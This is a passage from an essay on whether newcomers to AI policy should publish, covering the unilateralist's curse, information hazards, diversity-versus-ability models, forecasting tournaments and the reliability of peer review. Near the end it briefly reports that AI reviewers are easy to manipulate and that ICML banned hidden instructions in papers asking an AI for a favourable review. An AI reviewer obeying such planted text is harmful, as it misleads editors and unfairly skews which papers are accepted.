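An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that conformity can help a powerful group at everyone else's expense. For example, society is better off if the bosses of a criminal cartel cannot cooperate. The paper also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, while many members of the public might have voted for it.

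The result therefore depends on who has a vote. The paper discusses including everyone the act would affect, or everyone competent to judge it, but leaves the question open. A newcomer to AI policy who defers to the established research groups has in effect given them all the votes. That makes sense if those groups know more and want the same things as everyone else, but it is harder to defend if their members have jobs, funding or friendships to protect.

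### Publishing and acting

An outsider can publish a policy proposal alone, but most of the harm it could do depends on officials adopting it. If a majority of five officials must approve a proposal worth −1, and they judge it independently and as well as the author, it will pass 3% of the time. This protection is weaker if the officials all misjudge the proposal in the same way. It is also weaker if they trust the author too much to check, which would make a bad report from a respected institute more dangerous than the same report from a stranger.

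Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a similar point about drug research. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because the later stages exist to catch such problems. Markets, courts and politics likewise make use of people who are overconfident or wrong. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, and gives rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies as examples. He places future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

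Some products of policy research can do damage before anyone can check them, and the clearest example is a true but dangerous fact. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea. It may also come from drawing attention to something already public, since a would-be attacker has many options and benefits from learning which ones experts fear. A mistaken forecast or a foolish bill may also do harm, but the definition covers only true information.

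Policy discussion has created such hazards. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that Japan started a biological weapons programme after the international ban on using such weapons suggested that Western powers considered them useful. It also reports that American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own. In AI policy, a report that explained exactly how to evade a new export control could be hazardous in the same way, even if the author only wanted the government to close the loophole.

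But secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. This severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the sequence was so different from known types and that existing antitoxins did not work. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it.

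Authors can do little to take back dangerous information once they have disclosed it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release such information permanently, and that repeating what is already public adds to the harm. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is just as permanent. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the resulting access as permanent and widely distributed. But publishing weights releases a working product, while an essay recommending it has no effect until a developer agrees.

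A badly drafted bill is harmless until a legislature passes it, but repairing it after that takes a second majority. Slogans are harder to control because no official has to approve them. 80,000 Hours disowned the slogan "earning to give" but could not get people to forget it. A single organisation can also start a campaign that turns a technical question into a partisan dispute, which may be equally hard to undo. This is a particular danger in a fragile field.

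Mistakes in most papers can be corrected. If a forecast rests on a wrong growth rate or a proposal overlooks an existing law, a critic can point this out and the author can post a correction. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversible mistakes still waste effort and may do harm before anyone notices. These are stronger reasons to check a paper before relying on it than to prevent its publication.

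### The historical record

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein argues that people who acted without general consent have done far more good than harm. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. He argues that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress, because people already conform out of loyalty to friends and fear of punishment or of losing money or a promotion. In areas such as weapons technology, he writes, the dangers are well known and altruists acting alone are a small part of the problem, so anyone who wants to stop a project should name the specific harm.

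However, Tubman and Schindler are poor tests of the model, because it assumes that people make random errors while trying to serve the common good, which slaveholders and Nazis were not trying to do. A commenter on Hornbein's post raises the same objection to the cases of Ellsberg and Galileo. These cases are good evidence for protecting dissenters when powerful people have aims other than the common good, but they are weaker evidence about colleagues who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

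In the curse paper, Bostrom and colleagues make much of the same concession as Hornbein. They admit that it is unclear from history whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm, because "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" began much of what people now regard as progress. In 2013 they had called the implication that Galileo should have kept quiet "embarrassing". They offer two main explanations. People may remember the successes better than the failures, or earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. In the second case, a remedy for the curse helps only if that deference has gone. They suspect that it has largely gone from science, where careers now depend on originality.

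That may be less true of newcomers to AI policy, who need the approval of a few employers and funders. They have a motive to say something original but also to avoid offending the people who might hire them, and nobody has measured which motive is stronger.

Some of Hornbein's readers replied that new technology makes the past a poor guide. One argued that somebody else would have invented the machine gun slightly later if its inventor had held back, whereas a future invention might end human history or make it much safer. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same. The first reader is right that a larger possible loss justifies more caution, even if mistakes are no more common than before, but that caution applies to building and releasing dangerous things and to information hazards. It has little bearing on an essay about how to license AI developers.

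Another commenter proposed a rule close to the authors' own slogan: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form and voice their own views, but combine many views before taking an important step. The commenter thought this would be difficult in practice because people worried about unilateral action tend to discourage the independent thinking that makes a combined judgement worth having.

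Joint decisions also require contact with the other people involved, which outsiders often lack. For most work, outsiders can publish a draft and ask for criticism instead. But someone who has found an information hazard cannot safely do that, and needs a competent person who will read a private message from a stranger.

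## Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

Each new participant might make a harmful mistake, but might also notice something everyone else has missed. Newcomers are most useful when they think differently from the people already in a field and know enough to make use of that difference. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off, and there is some evidence on it from medicine, industrial research and forecasting, but very little of it concerns people without any professional position.

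### Why the best people can get stuck together

Suppose an organisation with a hard problem has tested 1,000 applicants and found them all capable. It can hire the twenty highest scorers or twenty applicants chosen at random. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe conditions under which the random twenty do better. The top scorers tend to approach the problem the same way, so they get stuck at the same point.

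Romaniega (2023) criticises this work in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* but gives a small example that makes the idea clear. In policy terms, the example is a draft law with four possible versions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can turn the 25-point version into the 50-point one and the 75-point version into the 100-point one, but she cannot see how to improve the 50-point version. Ben can only get from 50 to 75, and Carla can only get from 25 to 50. If each version is equally likely to be the starting point, Ann working alone ends with 75 points on average, while Ben and Carla each end with about 69.

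Ann is the best of the three drafters, but a second person who thinks exactly like her would add nothing. Ben and Carla together average 81 points, which is more than two copies of Ann would score. Ann and Ben together always reach 100. Carla doesn't help Ann, because Ann already knows the one thing Carla can do. A newcomer helps only if they can make progress from a point where the others are stuck.

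Hong and Page tested the idea on a larger problem in a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. In a group, each member started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could improve on the result. With steps of up to 12, there were 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average of 94.5, against 92.6 for groups of the ten that did best individually. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5.

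The solvers in this simulation were almost equally good. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random reduced the group's skill very little. An organisation that picks someone unfamiliar with the subject over a specialist may lose much more skill.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group almost certainly includes everyone needed to reach the best solution. The top performers from a much larger pool, by contrast, are all copies of the same person and get stuck where that person does. The theorem requires that everyone agree on which solutions are better and that nobody ever make a solution worse. No one person can find the best solution from every starting point, but someone in the pool must be able to change any solution that falls short of it. One person must also be the single best performer.

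### The dispute over the mathematics

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose there are six types of problem solver, all equally common. Fifty chosen at random will almost certainly include every type, and the theorem assumes that all six together always succeed. In a pool of ten thousand, the best fifty will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, and the theorem assumes that this solver sometimes fails alone and gains nothing from copies. The random group must therefore do better. But an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, and ten people painting a house would divide up the walls.

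Thompson also found an error. The published theorem allows two solutions to have the same value, so a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything. Thompson gives an example with three solvers who meet all the stated conditions but do no better together than the best of them alone. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the theorem.

The simulation does not depend on the theorem. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but credited it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search, rather than to diversity. If diversity were responsible, the most diverse groups should do best, but groups with the highest possible diversity scores did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson added that the scores could just as well measure "hostility", since they count how often two solvers disagree.

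Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called most of these criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he valued the point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that the argument depends on how diversity is measured. Hong and Page's score counts a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, even though both can try the same moves. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, built groups to cover as many different steps as possible rather than choosing members at random. These groups did significantly better than random ones. This result answers Thompson's objection to the simulation, but not the objection to using the simulation as a guide to hiring.

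### When expertise carries over

Grim and colleagues ran the original simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won in 97.6% of them. But they noticed that the "best" solvers on one landscape were no better than anyone else on the next. These solvers had been lucky rather than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

To model expertise, Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points on the circle more alike, so that a good answer usually had other good answers near it. Certain step lengths then worked well across landscapes. Once the randomly set values were more than about four points apart on average, groups of the best individuals did better than random groups. Their lead was small but consistent, at 0.760 to 0.756 in one typical comparison. It disappeared when solvers could draw on a much wider range of steps, because the best solvers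 still resembled each other and left most of that range untried.

Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions that exclude the unlimited copies. He still considers diversity one important factor among others. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude from their own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

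The models are therefore more useful for finding questions than for answering them. One such question is whether skill at a task carries over from past cases. Someone who has drafted ten product safety laws will probably draft the eleventh better than a clever beginner, so a government that wants an AI liability bill has good reason to hire that person. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens when AI systems do most AI research, so on that subject the established experts may resemble Hong and Page's lucky solvers, though a newcomer could still do worse. The argument for variety holds only if somebody in the wider pool can improve on the current answer and the group will recognise the improvement.

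### Dropping a good idea too early

Outsiders may also help because they have not heard everything the insiders have. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two believe in it enough to try it, and by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. If all four share these results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which produces no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

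If the most optimistic researcher had known only about their own disappointing result, their estimate would have been 56%. They would have tried again and might have found the truth.

Zollman simulated larger groups in which each researcher saw only the results of certain colleagues. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw the results of two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. For six researchers, Zollman compared every possible pattern of connections and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In a loosely connected group, a run of unlucky results for the better treatment discourages only a few researchers, and the others keep testing it. Good results also spread slowly, which explains the delay.

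The benefit appears only under quite special conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied this difference for groups of six, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the circle's advantage in finding it was only about 2%. At 53%, the advantage disappeared, and keeping researchers apart only slowed them down. The advantage was larger for smaller groups and when researchers collected less data in each round.

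AI policy looks more like the difficult cases, since there are few trials and the results are hard to interpret. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a research community usually cannot tell which situation it is in and always has better ways to improve its chances than cutting connections between researchers. They think the robust lesson is that a field benefits when its members hold different beliefs for a while. Simulations in *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) suggest that partly isolated groups may be a good compromise, because they preserve different approaches while letting good solutions spread.

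Outsiders can supply some of this variety without anyone having to withhold information from colleagues. If a private group dropped an idea after a few discouraging conversations, it could be worth having someone who wasn't there try again. But the outsider's conclusions have to reach the group. In Zollman's circles, every researcher has two neighbours who see the results, whereas an unaffiliated author may have no readers. An outsider who gets all their information from the same forums and newsletters as the insiders also isn't very isolated, so they may add less variety.

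### What happened when leading scientists died

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They studied 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that matches papers by subject to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these researchers had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading researchers were still alive.

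After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The increase was greatest among the most cited papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

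Most of the additional work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from elsewhere. Their papers did not generally overturn what was already known.

The stars had hardly any formal power to keep these people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, compared with 4% for the other half. The rise also appeared smaller where a star's co-authors sat on grant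 panels or where researchers in the subfield mostly wrote papers with each other, but many of these differences were too uncertain to rely on. If AI policy works the same way, a journal or foundation that is open to everyone may still hear from few people who disagree with the field's best-known researchers.

Few of the newcomers in this study were publishing for the first time, and Azoulay and colleagues could trace the careers only of people who held posts at American medical schools or had NIH grants. In AI policy, their closest counterpart would be a professor of nuclear history who starts writing about AI treaties. The study provides almost no evidence about people with no research career.

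It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they were writing papers in these subfields instead of in others. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions and suggest that gatekeeping could help a field in its early years, when researchers need shared methods and assumptions to build on each other's work. They also warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently. AI policy research was at that early stage when Flynn advised newcomers in 2017, so the study does not show that the advice was wrong at the time.

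### An open contest

Entering an open contest is more like being an unknown author, because anyone can enter and the judges do not know whose work they are reading. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies with large research departments had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offered prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their field. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women being further from the centre of the scientific establishment.

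This does not mean that the average physicist is better at chemistry than the average chemist. The solvers chose which problems to attempt, and a physicist may enter a chemistry contest only after having an unusual idea. The companies also employed chemists, and had little reason to offer a prize for a problem those chemists could solve easily. The contests therefore probably included many problems on which the usual methods had failed, where a different approach is most useful.

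Bad entries also did little harm. A company needed only one good answer and could test a proposed solution before using it, so even hundreds of poor entries took up only the time needed to read and reject them. A ministry that invites proposals for an AI law can also ignore most of them, but it can't test the one it likes in a laboratory before adopting it.

### Specialists and generalists on AI

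The most direct comparison on AI comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. Its participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Most superforecasters were outsiders to AI, though their records set them apart from most other outsiders. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams over several months and could revise them.

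In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

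In 2025, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the first questions to resolve. It found no significant difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

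A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. The superforecasters, who were the outsiders, made the same mistake as the experts but to a greater degree. Familiarity with the technology seems to have helped the experts a little, but their forecast was still far off.

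Four benchmarks are not much evidence, especially because they are closely related. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. A reader also cannot use the scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk, because the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

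The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy for forecasts about AI. In the first results, published in 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. The public expected considerably less progress than the experts. These forecasts extend further into the future than those scored in 2025, so for most of them agreement is not yet evidence of accuracy.

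### Policy questions without an answer key

Most policy proposals can't be tested like a chemical process or checked on a set date like a forecast. If a country licenses AI developers and has no serious accident, the law may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Readers therefore have to judge a proposal by its arguments and by what they know of its author, and a persuasive mistake can survive for years. People may also disagree about which outcome would be best or which problem deserves attention first, whereas Hong and Page's solvers all rank solutions the same way.

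But outsiders can check parts of many policy papers. A bill may duplicate an existing statute, a forecast may depend on an arithmetic error, or a report may misstate what a treaty requires. An outsider who finds such a mistake can point to the line and show what is wrong with it, as one did with the model behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast. Readers can judge the criticism without knowing anything about the critic. Unstated assumptions are harder to test, but readers can examine them once someone has named them. The outsider who saw the private strategy documents named one after reading only a few.

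The contest is a reasonable guide for these tasks because many people can look, even if most find nothing, and one correct objection is enough to improve the paper. It is a poorer guide to broad recommendations. An outsider who argues that a treaty would work better than a licensing law has no comparable way to show this, and needs a reader with the knowledge and time to follow the whole argument.

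## How well does peer review separate good work from bad?

Peer review can give expert readers even to an author who knows nobody in the field, because an editor recruits them. Many academics and officials treat it as the mark of serious work. The economist Tyler Cowen has called on people who predict disaster from AI to submit their arguments to peer review. Whether that would help depends on how reliably reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

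### How papers and reports get checked

A journal editor first reads each manuscript and rejects many immediately, which academics call desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to a few outside specialists, usually anonymous, who comment on the work and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. The editor then decides. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* says the process is meant to improve manuscripts and pick out the more valuable ones. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* puts the worldwide cost of peer review at about £1.9 billion a year.

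A machine-learning conference reviews thousands of papers at once. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at NeurIPS in 2021. The conference received 9,122 papers in May, and almost all had at least three reviews by early August. Authors had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed each paper, and a more senior researcher recommended a decision. Authors heard the result at the end of September. Reviewers did not see the authors' names, so an unknown author could be judged on the same terms as a professor.

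None of the reviewers was paid. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of this work. The workload grows every year. AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and had to triple its review committee to 28,000.

A think tank usually chooses the reviewers for its own authors' work. Colleagues comment on a draft, a few outside experts may do the same, and a research director decides when it is ready. Some institutions, such as RAND in the United States, require formal reviews by people who did not work on the project, while others rely on informal comments. This process can be much faster than journal review, and the reviewers may be excellent. But they normally know who wrote the report, the think tank often has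 a funder waiting for it, and outsiders cannot submit their own papers for review.

AI companies also review papers internally. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its dangers.

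### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested its peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
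| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

In 2021, each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed less often than that, but their decisions were closer to a lottery than to full agreement. About half the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. The 2014 figure is very uncertain because it is based on fewer than 90 acceptances, but the larger 2021 experiment produced nearly the same result.

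The results were more arbitrary when the committees were more selective. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers to feature prominently at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The organisers asked senior committee members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, they described the paper as borderline. Other disagreements were about how much a contribution mattered. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them.

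Authors were not good judges either. They typically gave their own papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% were accepted. In about a third of cases, co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

No one has run an experiment of this kind in AI policy. Policy papers depend more on political judgement than machine-learning papers do, so their reviewers probably agree even less often.

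### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two committees disagree about a paper, one of them must be wrong, assuming there is a right answer. The committees disagreed about 203 papers in 2021, so at least 203 of their 1,764 decisions (11.5%) were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because two committees can also make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting their references. They would agree perfectly, but their decisions would have nothing to do with quality.

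Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones than for all of them to reject the same kind of paper. An outsider whose good paper is rejected by chance can try another conference. But trying again will not help if reviewers everywhere dislike the author's approach, and an experiment with two committees from the same community cannot detect that dislike.

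A paper's score depends partly on which reviewers it happens to get. Cortes and Lawrence treated each of about 6,000 review scores from the experiment as the sum of three parts: a view of the paper that all its reviewers shared, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half the remaining variation came from personal opinion. Adding reviewers averages out some of that variation, but each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

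Testing reviewers' accuracy directly requires papers with known faults. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses improved their ability to find errors only slightly.

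A reviewer who finds 2.6 errors out of nine misses about 71% of them. If all the errors were equally easy to find and reviewers searched independently, three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, and ten would find about 97%. Real reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult errors, so the true figures are probably lower. A peer-reviewed policy paper may therefore still contain serious mistakes.

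Review can still improve a paper. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016) mentions a deliberately simplified experiment in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after reviewers looked at people's solutions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study of medical trials in which reviewers missed more omissions than they caught, but the trials' authors thought most of the requested changes, such as toning down a conclusion, had helped.

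### What became of rejected papers

Another way to test reviewers is to compare their decisions with later citations. This is a rough measure, since researchers also cite papers because they are fashionable or wrong. Cortes and Lawrence checked the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

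Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Selection may explain part of this contrast, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and it is hard to find a correlation when scores barely differ.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals: the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published only 62, and other journals later published 757. Papers with better reviews generally got more citations. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

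If the journals had chosen their 62 papers by lottery from all those that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that editors were biased against the best work, though editors who were good at recognizing it would surely have caught several. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, also pointed out that a journal may reject an excellent paper because it falls outside the journal's subject.

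Journals are better at screening out weak papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts eventually received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. If outsiders submit mostly weak work and occasionally something original, reviewers like these would reject much of the weak work, but also some of the original papers that make outsiders worth reading.

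### Reviews written with AI

AI can now write better reviews than well-paid experts. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct, even though journal editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons.

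King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, which conflict. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which was which, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Planted errors, like those Schroter and colleagues used, would measure the accuracy of reviews more directly than editors' preferences do.

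*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were fully AI-generated. AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

AI may already be affecting which papers are accepted. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites a finding that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 significantly influenced scores and acceptance rates. But reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so some of this influence may come from the reviewers rather than the AI.

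AI reviewers have weaknesses that matter to outsiders. King and Worthington list earlier studies in which AI failed to reward novelty or favoured authors for their institution, seniority or fame. Hiding authors' names would remove much of this favouritism, but it would not make AI reward novelty. Ananya (2026) also reports, in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, that it is not hard for authors to manipulate AI reviewers. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask an AI for a favourable review.

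If most journals relied on the same few models, a paper that one model misjudged could be rejected everywhere. Authors would lose the protection that Cortes and Lawrence saw in having reviewers who make different mistakes.

AI reviews used before submission, though, may help outsiders more than anyone else. People working alone often have nobody to read a draft, whereas researchers at an institute can ask colleagues. With AI, they can get detailed criticism in minutes, then fix an arithmetic error or add a statute they overlooked before a busy expert sees the paper.

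### Journals or forums

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to submit their papers to academic review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that they should submit much more often. According to Transformer, Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

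Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise. Academics are more likely to engage with work that states its claims precisely and explains how it relates to earlier research. Someone who had shown forum posts to machine-learning researchers supported this, saying that some had assumed journals had good reasons for rejecting an author they had never heard of, and others could not understand the posts. Krueger added, "cynically", that unpublished research is protected from competition, since anyone who wants to work on the subject has to come and ask. That would make reluctance to publish a form of gatekeeping, even if nobody intended it.

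The main objection to peer review is the time it takes. A full-time safety researcher who had not sought peer review replied that preparing conference papers could halve the research done on some projects. This researcher had reached many neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations, probably more than journal articles would have. A supporter of Krueger answered that few people contact strangers so energetically, and that early-career researchers without a doctorate find it hard to be taken seriously without a published record. The supporter also argued that writing clearly takes authors effort but mostly benefits others, so authors who consider only themselves will do too little of it.

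Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objects to how long peer review takes. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." NeurIPS took four months in 2021. Delay matters in policy too, because a review that arrives after a vote cannot influence the result. Authors can avoid most of the delay by posting a preprint on the day they submit, although arXiv's rules now make this harder for position papers. Early readers then see an unreviewed version, but they can correct their view later if the reviewers find a mistake.

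Wei Dai, who developed an influential theory of rational choice with help from online forums and mailing lists, argues in *online discussion is better than pre publication peer review* that forums do the whole job of peer review better than journals do. Dai reasons that every specialist on a forum can see all the new work in their field, and only one has to recognise a promising post and point it out to the others. At a journal, a paper's fate depends on the few people the editor happens to choose. Forum critics also write in public, so a careless comment can hurt their reputation.

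But somebody has to look at the post first. An academic told Dai that academics had given up filtering out cranks because it takes so much effort. Dai suggested that busy people read only posts that already have many votes or favourable comments from someone they trust. This saves them time but leaves unknown authors with no votes unread. Simply Statistics likewise argues that if public criticism after publication replaced journals, popularity and Twitter followers would decide what people read. Its author concedes that prestigious journals are biased towards famous names, but says anyone can still get a paper into one.

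Peer review gives every author who gets past the editor two or three readers. On a forum, a famous forecast can attract far more scrutiny than any journal would arrange, but an obscure policy memo may attract none. Reviewers also have to look for faults. One participant in Dai's discussion said that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in a paper, and that the same reviewers might have ignored it if it had appeared online. Anonymity also helps newcomers to a small field, who may not want to criticise a possible employer in public.

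Krueger and Dai also disagree about funding. Krueger suggested that funders require researchers to produce work that outsiders can read and assess. Dai warned against requiring academic publication, because researchers would start writing papers to collect publications and citations, as many academics do. Dai also did not want funders to base grants on forum discussions, since that would give people a reason to politicize them. Dai preferred several kinds of institution, so that they would not all have the same blind spots.

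### How much proof should a law need?

Governments also have to decide how much evidence to require before they act. In the United States, the standard has changed with the president. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), the Biden administration committed agencies in 2021 to using the best available science, and the Trump administration withdrew this policy in 2025 and told them to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Outsiders can send evidence to federal agencies by commenting on proposed rules, but a demand for stronger evidence would still favour people with data and laboratories.

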